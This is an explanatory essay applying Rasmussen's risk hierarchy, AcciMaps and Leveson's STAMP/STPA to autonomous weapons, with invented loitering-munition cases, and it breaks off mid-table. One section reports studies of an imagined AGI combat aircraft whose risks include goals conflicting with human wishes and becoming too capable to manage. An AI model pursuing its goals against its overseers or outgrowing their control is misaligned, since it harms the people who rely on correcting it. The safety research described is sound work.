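# Sociotechnical Models of Control Applied to Autonomous Weapons

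## Why control is sought in organizations as well as operators

Sociotechnical models of control are methods from safety science for working out how an organization keeps a dangerous process within limits, and why it sometimes fails. A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organizations and technology whose behaviour depends on how they interact, such as an airline, a chemical plant or an air-defence battery. Two widely used models go back to Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) and Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Both grew out of work on industrial and transport accidents. Applied to autonomous weapons, they extend the analysis from the soldier at the console to everyone whose decisions shape what the weapon can do.

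An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This closely follows the wording of a US Department of Defense directive, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most commonly cited definition. Government experts meeting at the United Nations have drafted a similar definition. Their December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. Such weapons are unusual in that the user does not choose, and may not even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike, as described in a passage that the campaign group Article 36 quotes in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024).

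A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people who formally decide. In the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), the legal scholar Mitt Regan discusses Israel's use of such software in Gaza. Algorithms generate lists of people and buildings as potential targets, and humans decide whether to strike them, which formally makes the software quite different from an autonomous weapon. But Regan reports that some observers worry that people under orders to strike as many targets as possible, as fast as possible, may assume the software is right.

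Meaningful human control is the contested requirement that people keep morally and legally sufficient control over the use of force. The ICRC still used the phrase in November 2026, in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN experts' draft instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" because, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), US officials thought "control" might imply a weapon that depends on constant human input. Turkey raised a similar concern at the September 2026 session, where, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate stated for the record that the draft's references to control do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Human Rights Watch (2026), by contrast, asked for "human" to be attached to both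 "judgment" and "control". Much of this disagreement over wording is about how much must depend on a person at the moment of attack.

### The operator with a stop button

In the usual picture, one person watches one weapon on a screen and can stop it. Firlej and Taeihagh call this "finger on the button" control and distinguish it from control by design, which people exercise beforehand through legal review, testing and training. They imagine a weapon that picks its own targets after a human has set the terms of the selection. An operator may veto each engagement but has very little time to do so. Whether she controls the weapon depends on matters she did not settle, such as how quickly it fires, what her screen shows and how well her training prepared her for its mistakes. In the US documents they studied, dated 2012 to 2018, Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidance on how an operator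 should carry out an override.

The picture also leaves out many people. Someone chose which features mark a person as a combatant and what level of confidence is enough to act on. Others collected the training data, designed the display, wrote the rules of engagement and trained the crew. A commander approved the weapon for a particular place, where conditions may differ from those in the data. Regan's Lieber Institute article lists several of these choices and says each can affect whether an attack is lawful, with or without a human making the final decision. The GGE on LAWS draft spreads its measures just as widely, and an operator at a console can carry out almost none of them. They include legal reviews, realistic simulations, training for the chain of command, steps to counter biased data, and limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

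Even definitions of meaningful human control that centre on the operator depend on the organization. Hepworth and colleagues take four recurring elements from earlier reviews: a trained and well-informed operator, a real means of intervening with enough time to use it, a predictable and well-tested system, and an accountability framework that runs from design to decommissioning. A stop button falls under the second element, while trainers, engineers, testers and institutions are responsible for the rest.

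### The feedback loop

Safety scientists use "control" in a sense that comes from engineering, and a thermostat is a simple example. Someone sets the dial to 20 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the device compares the reading with the setting and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. Once the room has warmed up, the heater switches off. If someone opens a window, the loop compensates for the lost heat, although nobody planned for the window to be opened.

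The thermostat is the controller, a term for any person, body or machine that issues instructions to keep a process within set limits. Switching the heater is its control action, and the temperature reading is its feedback, the information that tells a controller what the process is doing. The thermostat also has a process model, a picture of the state of what it controls, which consists of the current temperature and the built-in assumption that heating raises it. A sensor mounted directly above the radiator might register 20 °C while the far side of the room stays at 15 °C. The thermostat would then wrongly switch the heater off because its process model is wrong, even though no part has broken.

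A military commander works in the same kind of loop, but with slower and much richer signals. Hepworth and colleagues describe four functions of mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. The commander establishes an intent, assigns roles, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress. Intent is the goal, assigning roles and setting rules are control actions, and monitoring provides feedback. If reports arrive an hour late, the commander is responding to a situation that has already changed.

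Leveson lists four conditions that any controller must meet, taken from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The table shows how they apply to the two examples above and to the operator with a veto.

| Condition | Thermostat | Commander | Operator with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The temperature on the dial | The mission and the limits placed on it | A criterion for which engagements to stop |
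| Ability to act | Switching the heater | Orders, rules, withdrawing a weapon | A stop command that reaches the weapon in time |
| Feedback | The sensor reading | Reports and surveillance | A display of what the weapon is about to attack |
| Process model | Current temperature; heating raises it | A picture of the battle and of the unit's own state | A picture of the scene and of how the weapon chooses |

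A stop button meets one of these conditions, and only if there is time to press it. The requirement in the last cell of the table is especially demanding. Leveson notes that a person supervising an automated controller needs a model of the process and a model of the automation, and that surveys repeatedly find operators of advanced systems who do not understand how the automation works. Feedback can also mislead operators. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, operators commanded a valve to move and saw a signal that it had moved, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve.

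In a weapon system, software that only advises is still part of the control loop, because it shapes the process model of the person who decides. Leveson rejects the common argument that such software is not safety-critical. Control loops are also layered, so the rules that bind a crew are the control actions of a headquarters, which needs its own goal, means of acting, feedback and model of how crews actually use the weapon. One can ask whether a procurement office or a ministry has the same four things.

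### Explaining accidents by events and by systems

How investigators explain an accident largely determines which of these controllers they examine. An event-chain explanation works backwards from the loss. The chain has no natural beginning, so investigators have to choose where to stop. Leveson observes that inquiries meant to assign blame often stop once they reach someone suitable to blame. Rasmussen explains why investigators can nearly always find such a person. Instructions cover one task at a time while workers juggle several, so in practice nobody follows the instructions to the letter, and after an accident investigators will find some broken rule. Rasmussen was not surprised that accident reviews often named human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases. On this view, the figure reflects where investigators stop as well as how operators perform.

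In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, Colombia, turned towards mountains and crashed. The pilot had asked for the approach by way of Rozo, a radio beacon, and then typed R into the flight computer, which matched R to a different beacon near Bogotá. Nobody disputes these two actions, but Leveson lists seven accounts of the link between them, each enough to explain the sequence. One is that the crew skipped a check. Others are that the approach chart identified Rozo as R while the computer did not, that the computer gave no sign that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers, and that no worldwide standard governed the databases. An investigator who picks only the first account will blame pilot error, and the other problems will remain for the next crew.

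Chain-of-events models also suit accidents in which something fails, but some accidents happen when every component works. Leveson describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England whose programmers had been told that, if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal of low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when it had barely begun to increase the cooling water. As specified, it sounded the alarm and kept the water at that low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The design lacked a rule that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does. Weapon software can go wrong in the same way, by doing what its specification requires in a situation that its writers did not foresee.

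The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner shows how far the two kinds of explanation can differ. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the aircraft over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's equipment correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian signal, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one, and the captain authorized the missiles. The official investigation attributed this to human error under stress. The Lieber Institute article also points to an earlier design decision. An engineer had proposed displaying how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the developers left this out, so the crew had to compare altitude readings and do the subtraction in their heads or by hand during a gunfight with small boats. This is good evidence that the design made the altitude mistake more likely, but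 it does not explain the misreported signal or prove that a better display would have saved the aircraft.

### Where the two models came from

Rasmussen (1926–2018) worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where his group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous industrial plants. Accident records led them to study operators and their displays, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and finally legislators. They found that a different academic discipline studied each level and hardly anyone studied how the levels affected each other, at a time when technology was changing faster than management and management faster than the law. Rasmussen therefore treated risk management as a single control task that runs from parliament down to the dangerous process. The analyst asks about each decision-maker's objectives, information, competence and commitment.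 Commitment has no counterpart in Ashby's conditions, but it matters because a manager may be perfectly able to keep a process safe and still put output first. Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster traces the capsizing to people in vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management, scheduling and ship operation. They were each saving costs in their own area, and none of them could see the whole system.

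Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was responding to a different problem. Software was spreading through aircraft, spacecraft and factories, but established safety techniques looked for parts that break and were of little help with accidents like the one at the English reactor. In her model, STAMP, safety depends on enforcing constraints, or limits on behaviour, and an accident is a failure to enforce them at some level between the legislature and the machine. She builds on Rasmussen's model but argues that it applies control concepts only to the upper levels and still uses chains of events to describe what happens at and between levels. She also says it concentrates on what happens after a hazard is released and takes engineering design as given. STAMP extends the control analysis to the equipment and adds a hierarchy for development alongside the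 one for operations. This is Leveson's own reading of Rasmussen, but her point about design is important for autonomous weapons because many decisions about targets are made before deployment.

### Control or command

Hepworth and colleagues would limit the word "control" to a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They propose "meaningful human command" for the wider relationship, in which a machine acts on its own within a commander's intent. Australian military doctrine gives this distinction some support, since it ties command to responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, and defines control more narrowly as seeing that orders are carried out. They also argue that direct oversight needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam or exploit, that requiring a person to approve each step slows the machine down,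 and that it makes little sense to field an autonomous system and then forbid it to act autonomously.

An invented story illustrates the idea. An uncrewed ground vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to surgery, and the commander has told it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey, along with a recommendation. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it sets off anyway, and the commander approves the detour when it is already partly complete. The story is meant to show mission command working as intended. It seems less reassuring under Ashby's conditions, because the commander had neither feedback nor any way of acting while the link was down, and the vehicle passed a set limit during that time. Late approval does no harm when an ambulance run ends well, but it is useless for a missile strike that has already hit.

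In the engineering sense, command is also control, with longer delays and more discretion for the subordinate. Leveson notes that organizations commonly deal with slow feedback by delegating control downwards. The narrow usage still has an advantage, because if legal review, testing and training all count as control, an official can call a weapon controlled when nobody can stop it. Firlej and Taeihagh read the 2012 US directive as allowing "urgent military operational need" to justify waiving both the testing requirements and the operator's ability to intervene, which left legal review as the only binding check. The wide sense of control is useful only if the analyst checks whether the four conditions hold for each supposed controller.

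### Two questions

The first question is which controllers are missing. Hepworth and colleagues maintain that a hierarchy of control and a chain of human decisions always lead up to the deployment of an autonomous weapon, so responsibility never lapses. Such a chain may well exist, but people can make decisions without controlling anything. A necessary task, such as checking whether a battlefield still resembles the training data, may belong to nobody, or to an office that never receives the data it needs.

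The second is what to say about moral responsibility once that analysis is complete. Leveson deliberately asks why an accident happened rather than whom to punish, which is sensible for preventing the next one. But killing in war still raises the question of blame. The GGE on LAWS draft says that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability, while a system explanation spreads the causes of a death over dozens of people, most of whom did their jobs much as expected. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which a diagram of control loops does not solve.

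## Mapping the layers from government to weapon with Rasmussen's hierarchy

Analysts can use Rasmussen's hierarchy to list everyone who could be responsible for a control task, which they need to do before they can say that nobody is. The hierarchy has six levels: government, regulators, company, management, staff and work, where "work" means the hazardous process itself. People at each level interpret what reaches them from above and add local detail. Legislators set priorities between conflicting goals, such as safety and employment. Regulators turn the law into rules for particular kinds of workplace, a company fits the rules to its own equipment, managers make plans, and staff act on them. Information about how the process is going has to travel back up the levels.

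The military entries in this table translate Rasmussen's civilian levels. The last column lists the reports that should move up the hierarchy, with labels close to his.

| Rasmussen's level | Military counterpart | What it sends down | What it needs from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Legislature and defence ministry | Laws, budgets, policy on autonomy | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
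| Regulators | Weapons reviewers (lawyers and test authorities) | Approvals and their conditions | Incident reports |
| Company | Procurement office and manufacturer | Specifications, software, manuals | Reviews of how the weapon performs in service |
| Management | Headquarters | Rules of engagement, areas, tempo | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | The unit operating the weapon | Target settings, activation, vetoes | Observations and sensor data |
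| Work | The weapon and its surroundings | Force against a target | – |

An analyst fills in the table for one weapon in one kind of use. Rasmussen held that nobody can study control across all hazards at once, because controlling each hazard requires different things from the people higher in the hierarchy. The crew of a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has a few seconds to act, usually over open water. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, may search a town for an hour. The same minister may answer for both weapons but needs to know different things about each. Rasmussen distrusted the idea that management is a profession independent of what one manages. He cited a marine safety official who worried about safety at sea because banks and investors were increasingly running ships.

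### Where the translation fits badly

Salmon and Read (2025), in *Reimagining Rasmussen's risk management framework*, call the hierarchy arguably the most popular model of safety and risk in ergonomics, but note doubts about whether a model almost thirty years old suits present systems. For weapons, the most serious misfit is that the state is regulator, buyer and user at once. A defence ministry writes the policy, buys the weapon, commands the troops and often employs the reviewers, whereas a chemical company and its inspector answer to different institutions. An incident report may therefore reach the reviewers only through people who want the weapons programme to succeed.

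Separate institutions do not guarantee independence either. In the shipping accidents that Rasmussen mapped, shipowners influenced the classification societies that certify ships, and competition in the depressed market of the 1980s neutralised insurers and national administrations. It helps to note beside each box on the map who appoints and pays the people in it, and to mark any official who appears at two levels.

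The company level is also hard to map, because Rasmussen's company both chooses and runs its equipment. With autonomous weapons, a manufacturer develops the system and a military headquarters directs its use, so the hierarchy splits into a development branch and an operations branch, much like the two hierarchies in Leveson's model. Someone has to pass information between the branches, for example when an update changes how a deployed weapon classifies vehicles, and the lowest office with authority over both may be the ministry.

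A plant's staff also want hazardous material never to escape, whereas a weapon crew wants to launch the missile at the right target. The same launch can be a success or a disaster depending on what it hits, so the map has to include whatever distinguishes one from the other. Weapon crews also face an enemy, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that adversaries may deliberately create unstable and uncertain conditions. It also cites field studies of military and emergency teams whose members move in and out of each other's roles as a situation changes. An analyst who copies the hierarchy from an organisation chart may therefore get it wrong, and should ask people what they have done recently.

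### Decisions down, reports up

The hierarchy works as a control loop only if decisions reach the bottom in a usable form and reports reach the top in time to affect the next decision. Safety scientists call this vertical integration. Breaks in it tend to have recognisable symptoms. If a headquarters' rules do not reach its crews, two crews will treat the same scene differently, and each will describe its own habit as the rule. If unit reports do not get through, headquarters will keep planning with outdated information about the battlefield. Reviewers who hear nothing from the field leave an approval in place after the weapon has moved from desert to city. Crews with no contact with the manufacturer find out what an update did by watching the weapon behave differently.

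Rasmussen's shipping map has real examples of most of these problems. Shipowners and classification societies cooperated but did not adequately inform legislators. Designers relied on established practice while the technology was changing fast. Designers, shipyards and operators communicated poorly, and captains received too little guidance.

Even when a report reaches decision-makers, Rasmussen's work implies that it is useful only if they can compare its information with their objectives as they understand them. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), which uses his work to examine an American framework for managing AI risk, similarly argues that people need a description of an AI system at several levels, including what it is for, how it functions in practice and who has authority over it. For example, a minister who has promised to protect civilians learns little from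 a weapon's hit rate, because it counts a direct hit on the wrong vehicle as a success.

Legislatures receive reports on these programmes. Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* draws on the defence department's annual report for 2023–24, which records faster investment in uncrewed aircraft, and on plans to buy systems such as the Ghost Shark underwater vehicle. These reports help a legislature control spending, but it would also need reports on how the weapons behaved to control their use.

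Rules also lag behind technology. Rasmussen cites six to ten years as the typical time US regulators take to develop adequate detailed rules. The "general duty clause" offered a way around this delay by obliging employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards while letting them choose the method. The UN experts' phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" similarly sets an aim and leaves the means to people who know the context. But Rasmussen adds that governments typically had to back general duties with monitoring, and required companies to document and disclose how they were complying. Without a similar reporting duty, a general rule for autonomous weapons would be a control action with no feedback.

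### Drift

Even a hierarchy with well-connected levels can lose control through drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation. Rasmussen pictures people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and beyond the third, the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, the work is no longer safe. Managers push staff away from economic failure and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move practice towards the safety boundary. Small daily variations, which Rasmussen compares to the jostling of gas molecules, give people many chances to discover quicker ways of working.

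Suppose a unit operates loitering munitions that pick their own targets within a set area and attack after five minutes unless the operator vetoes. For each target, the operator spends four minutes consulting a list of protected sites, watching live video for civilians and calling the neighbouring unit to ask about friendly troops. With 40 targets in an eight-hour shift, this takes 160 minutes. Then an offensive begins and the number rises to 160, one every three minutes. The full procedure would now take more than ten hours per shift.

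The crews drop their checks gradually, without deciding to be careless. They first skip the telephone call when the map shows no friendly troops nearby, and nothing goes wrong. Then they consult the list only for buildings and cut their review of the video to forty seconds. Headquarters sees more attacks and no complaints, and plans the next week on the new figures. For this unit, the equivalent of economic failure is failing the mission or losing its munitions to a unit with better numbers. The crews feel the overload boundary every day, but they cannot see the safety boundary, the point at which the remaining checks stop catching wrong targets.

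The safety boundary can also move. Suppose that staff at headquarters used to compare the search area with troop positions every morning, but stopped because they knew the crews were making calls. Skipping either check is harmless as long as the other is still done. Rasmussen argues that in systems with several layers of defence, a lapse in one layer has no visible effect, so the safe limit for one group depends on which checks other groups have dropped. *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) describes a similar build-up of small failures and gives the command system behind the 1994 shootdown of two US Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq as one example.

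Pressure for speed can start at the top of the hierarchy. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by the think tank CNAS (2026), states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS considers the urgency appropriate, but expects alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue the objectives people intend, to become increasingly important. The statement is about AI in general and is not an instruction for crews to skip checks. But each level below has to turn it into plans and targets, and it is easier to set targets for speed than for care.

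Rasmussen bases the idea of drift partly on court reports from the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Because these cases all ended badly, they cannot show how many organisations drift and recover, or drift for decades without harm. His diagram also has no scale, so an analyst cannot use it to tell how close a unit is to the boundary of safe practice. It is more useful as a guide to what to measure: seconds spent per target, the share of calls actually made and the share of attacks vetoed, each compared with what the reviewers assumed when they approved the weapon. A shorter check does not prove that practice has become unsafe, because experienced crews get faster. Headquarters could test whether it has by putting false targets into a simulator and counting how many the crews catch at their current pace.

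Rasmussen expects people to use up a wider safety margin. If the munition waits eight minutes instead of five, headquarters may launch more munitions at once. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. Rasmussen puts more hope in finding the boundary, making it visible to the people near it and letting them practise there. In the invented unit, this could be a display of how many targets are waiting and how many seconds each will get, with a rule that launches stop when the seconds per target fall below a set number.

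### Drawing an AcciMap

Drift towards an accident happens over months and across several offices, so a timeline of the final hour will miss most of it. Rasmussen's AcciMap is a diagram that arranges an accident's contributing factors by organisational level. His example is a truck that went off the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The lower levels of the map show snow, a narrow road, another truck blocking the way, excessive speed and a boulder at the roadside. The higher levels show the transport schedule, the design of the tank, road maintenance and its budget, and national transport policy.

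An analyst can build one in seven steps:

1. Choose the critical event, the moment at which people lost control of the hazard, and note the harm that followed.
2. Draw a row for each level. Rasmussen's example has six, from government policy and budgeting down to equipment and surroundings.
3. Fill the bottom rows with the physical events, the actions of the people on the spot and the conditions they faced.
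4. For each entry, ask which earlier decisions or conditions made it possible, and place them in the row of whoever was responsible for them.
5. Draw arrows from causes to effects. Keep an arrow only if the effect would probably not have happened, or would have been much less likely, without the cause.
6. For each decision-maker, find out what they were trying to achieve in their normal work, under what limits, and what they could see.
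7. Write recommendations for the factors that somebody has the power to change.

Suppose one of the unit's munitions destroys a civilian water truck. The critical event is that the five minutes pass without a veto. The bottom rows show that the truck's outline resembled a rocket launcher's and that the video was checked for forty seconds while two other targets waited. The unit's row contains the shortened procedure, which nobody wrote down. Headquarters planned for 160 targets a shift without adding operators. The procurement office had not asked for a log of how long each check took, so headquarters had no easy way of noticing that checks had become shorter. The reviewers had approved the weapon on the assumption of a four-minute check but attached no condition about tempo. The ministry, in the top row, had asked for more attacks and received the figures it asked for.

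Step 6 is meant to show that each of these people was doing a normal job under pressure. Rasmussen thought that if an extra precaution had removed the final trigger, another trigger would very likely have set off the accident later. On that view, retraining the operator who missed the water truck would achieve little while the plan remained 160 targets a shift.

Two competent analysts can draw different maps of the same accident, because the steps leave a good deal to judgement. The analyst has to decide where to stop climbing, since an election led to the ministry's request, and a war led to the election. A reasonable rule is to stop where no one could have acted differently or where the evidence runs out, and to record which reason applied. With weapons, the evidence often runs out because it is secret, which can leave the top rows nearly empty however much the people there contributed.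 The analyst also has to guess what would otherwise have happened in order to draw the arrows. A task that nobody performed, as with the missing log of checks, will appear on the map only if the analyst thinks to look for it.

Military organisations have used Rasmussen's framework to study their own accidents. Qureshi's review for Australia's defence research organisation covers air force maintenance workers' exposure to chemicals while servicing F-111 aircraft. The hierarchy fits that case well because the air force was like any ordinary employer with a hazardous workplace. A strike on the wrong target is harder to map, for the reasons given above.

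### Looking ahead to weapons that do not exist yet

Rasmussen intended this kind of mapping for prevention, as the title of Rasmussen and Svedung's *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000) suggests, although investigators have mostly used AcciMaps after accidents. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (2022), by Brady and Naikar of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, adapts the hierarchy to the design of future work. Their tool, the Sociotechnical Influences Space, helps designers identify the societal, governmental, regulatory, organisational, human and technological factors that affect a system before assigning tasks to people or machines. It covers both the needs of society and the pressure for change that new technology creates from the bottom of the hierarchy.

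For an autonomous weapon, a change from below might be a sensor that recognises vehicles at twice the previous range. That makes longer missions possible, which changes what headquarters will ask for and what reviewers ought to test. A public demand to spare civilians, coming from above, might become a requirement for the display or crew size. Brady and Naikar tried the tool on workforces that mix people and artificial agents. They say further research must establish whether it is feasible in a range of fields, how the method should work in detail and whether it improves designs. So far it is a promising way to organise questions at an early stage.

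Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, went further and looked for risks in an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AGI). The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes the wider project, defines AGI as systems that can perform every intellectual task a human can. Salmon's profile at the Future of Life Institute calls the aircraft The Executor and mentions a sister system, MILTON, for managing road traffic.

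The researchers combined two methods. Work domain analysis describes a system as a network that runs from its purposes, through the values and functions that serve them, down to physical objects. In the "broken nodes" version, the analyst asks, for each item in the network, what would happen if the system failed to achieve it or handled it badly. The other method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, maps the tasks, the people and machines that perform them, and the information they use. In its "broken links" version, the analyst cuts one connection at a time. For example, the analyst might suppose that news of a ceasefire never gets from headquarters to the aircraft, then work out what the aircraft would do.

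The study sorts the risks into five categories:

- **Sub-optimal performance:** the AGI does its job badly.
- **Goal alignment:** its goals come into conflict with what people want from it.
- **Super-intelligence:** it becomes too capable for people to manage.
- **Over-control:** the trouble comes from too much control rather than too little.
- **Enfeeblement:** people lose skills or abilities by relying on the machine.

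Salmon and colleagues conclude that defence organisations' existing design and testing processes can handle most of the performance risks. The other categories of risk need new controls, and conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence. They propose controls on AGI developers, within the AGI itself and in the broader sociotechnical system. In the hierarchy, controls on developers fall mainly to the manufacturer and the procurement office, though a legislature may have to impose them. Controls within the AGI belong at the bottom, in the weapon. The broader controls would fall to units, headquarters, reviewers and government.

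*It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same imagined aircraft, used broken nodes alone. It found that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued some goals at the expense of other values, or when people could no longer manage it, rather than from poor performance. *Summoning the demon?* (Read and Salmon) reached the same conclusion with three methods. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since the papers come from overlapping teams and concern one invented system. The finding about super-intelligence also depends on the starting assumption that the machine can match people at every intellectual task, which makes it easy to find ways for it to outgrow them.

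Such studies also do not yield probabilities. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) applied the broken-links method to an imagined AGI that manages road transport and identified 363 risks. That count depends on how many links the analysts drew and how many consequences they thought of for each, and no accident record exists to check it against. Studying an imagined system can still show which reports a design relies on and which failures nobody has a plan for. The finding about goals does not depend on general intelligence, since the crews with 160 targets a shift and their headquarters were already pursuing one goal at the expense of other values.

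## Drawing the control structure and finding unsafe actions with STAMP

Once an analyst has mapped the people whose decisions shape a weapon, the next job is to examine each instruction that passes between them, or from them to the weapon, and work out how it could cause harm. STAMP, Leveson's model, comes with a procedure for doing this before a loss occurs: STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain it in a handbook for practitioners. It has four steps:

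1. Define the losses and hazards.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. List the unsafe control actions.
4. Find the scenarios that could produce them.

Every step uses the example of an invented infantry company with loitering munitions. An operator loads a list of target types and launches a munition into a search area, where the onboard software compares camera images with the list and dives at the first match without waiting for approval. As the dive begins, the munition sends the operator a picture of its target. She has seconds to order it to abort, whereas the operator in the earlier example had five minutes.

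### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, and they have to agree on a list before the analysis begins. Leveson and Thomas allow the list to include a failed mission or a damaged reputation as well as deaths. For a weapon this is an awkward choice. If the company leaves out mission failure, the best munition is one that never takes off, and commanders will ignore the results. If it includes mission failure, somebody has to rank it openly against civilian deaths. The company settles on four losses, in order of priority:

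- **L-1:** death or injury of civilians
- **L-2:** death or injury of friendly troops
- **L-3:** damage to a hospital or other protected site
- **L-4:** failure of the mission

The list leaves out enemy deaths because killing the enemy is the weapon's purpose. This does not answer the objection that war is not an accident.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a nuclear power station. A release of radioactive material, a nearby city and the direction of the wind may all contribute to deaths, but the engineers control only the release, so the release is the hazard. Civilians in the search area are like the wind in that example. The company cannot stop a family from walking down a street, but it has some control over where its munitions dive. It writes down three hazards, each with the losses it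 could lead to:

- **H-1:** A munition is diving at a point with civilians, friendly troops or a protected site within its blast radius [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- **H-2:** An armed munition comes down outside the area cleared for it [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- **H-3:** An approved target is still in action after the time by which the mission needs it stopped [L-4].

Beginners often list causes as hazards. "Camera failure" is a possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who lists it as a hazard will look for broken cameras and overlook a working camera that points the wrong way. "Armed munition in flight" is dangerous, but the weapon is useless without it, so the aim is not to prevent it. "Munition attacks unsafely" is circular, because the hazards are supposed to define "unsafe". Leveson and Thomas also advise against long lists. An analyst with more than seven to ten hazards should probably merge some and save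 the detail for later.

An analyst derives a safety constraint by inverting a hazard. From H-1, the company derives the constraint "A munition must not dive at a point with civilians, friendly troops or a protected site within its blast radius." It adds a second constraint in case the first is violated, "If a munition does so, something must detect this and turn the munition away before impact." Neither constraint mentions an operator or an abort button, because Leveson and Thomas warn against building a particular solution into a constraint so early. An analyst who wrote "the operator must abort the attack" would be assuming that the operator is able to abort it.

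### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram of all the controllers, with those that have more authority placed higher. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The company's structure has five controllers. The process they are all trying to control, the flight of the munition and the explosion of its warhead, is at the bottom. The control actions are numbered 1 to 8 in the table.

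| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | 1. Approve the munition for a type of terrain | Test results; a yearly summary of strikes |
| Brigade headquarters | 2. Set the search area; 3. Suspend use | Daily numbers of launches and hits |
| Company commander | 4. Order a launch | The operator's spoken reports |
| Operator | 5. Load the target list; 6. Launch; 7. Abort | The munition's position; a picture at the start of the dive |
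| Onboard software | 8. Dive | Camera images, satellite position, airspeed |

The control structure should include the onboard software, which makes the final choice of target, and the information that travels back up the chain of command. An organization chart shows who outranks whom among the ministry, the brigade and the company, but it leaves out the software and the feedback. It would not show, for example, that brigade headquarters learns how many munitions hit something but not what they hit.

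Engineers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and draw the equipment. A command to a remotely piloted aircraft may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a transmitter, a satellite and a receiver. Leveson and Thomas leave all of these out of the first diagram, which only needs to show that the pilot has some way of sending the command. The analyst returns to them in the fourth step to look for reasons why a command might not arrive. Labels should describe the content of a message, such as "picture at the start of the dive", rather than use vague terms like "status" or "data link".

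To work out what feedback a controller needs, the analyst starts with its responsibility. The operator is responsible for stopping dives that would hit the wrong people. Her process model, the understanding of the situation that she acts on, therefore has to include everyone within the blast radius, and the photograph has to be wide enough to show them. Engineers who see the photograph as a way to confirm the target may crop it tightly around the vehicle and cut out the people beside it.

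Analysts sometimes find it hard to decide which of two parties controls the other. When the munition reports that it has found a target, the operator stops what she is doing to look, but the munition does not control her. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about pilots, who can make air traffic controllers respond by declaring an emergency but have no authority over them. Control involves pursuing a goal and usually supervising whoever carries out the instruction. Drawing an arrow in the wrong direction tends to do little harm, because the analyst will later ask what happens if the message is late or missing, whichever way the arrow points.

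An arrow shows only that a way to send an instruction exists or will exist, not that anyone obeys the instruction. If brigade headquarters suspends use at noon and the company keeps launching until three, the diagram still contains an arrow for the order.

Some faults are visible as soon as the diagram is finished. Brigade headquarters can suspend use of the munition, but a daily count of hits gives it no reason to. In other systems, a controller may receive feedback that it has no power to act on, or two controllers may be able to send conflicting orders to the same machine, which needs a separate analysis.

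### Eight control actions and 32 entries

A control action is unsafe if, in a particular context, it leads to a hazard. This can happen in four ways:

- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

The company has eight control actions, so it needs a table with eight rows and four columns, which makes 32 entries to examine. This is not the number of unsafe actions, because one entry may contain several and another none. The row for "abort" has five:

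| Not giving it | Giving it | Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Stopping too soon or continuing too long |
|---|---|---|---|
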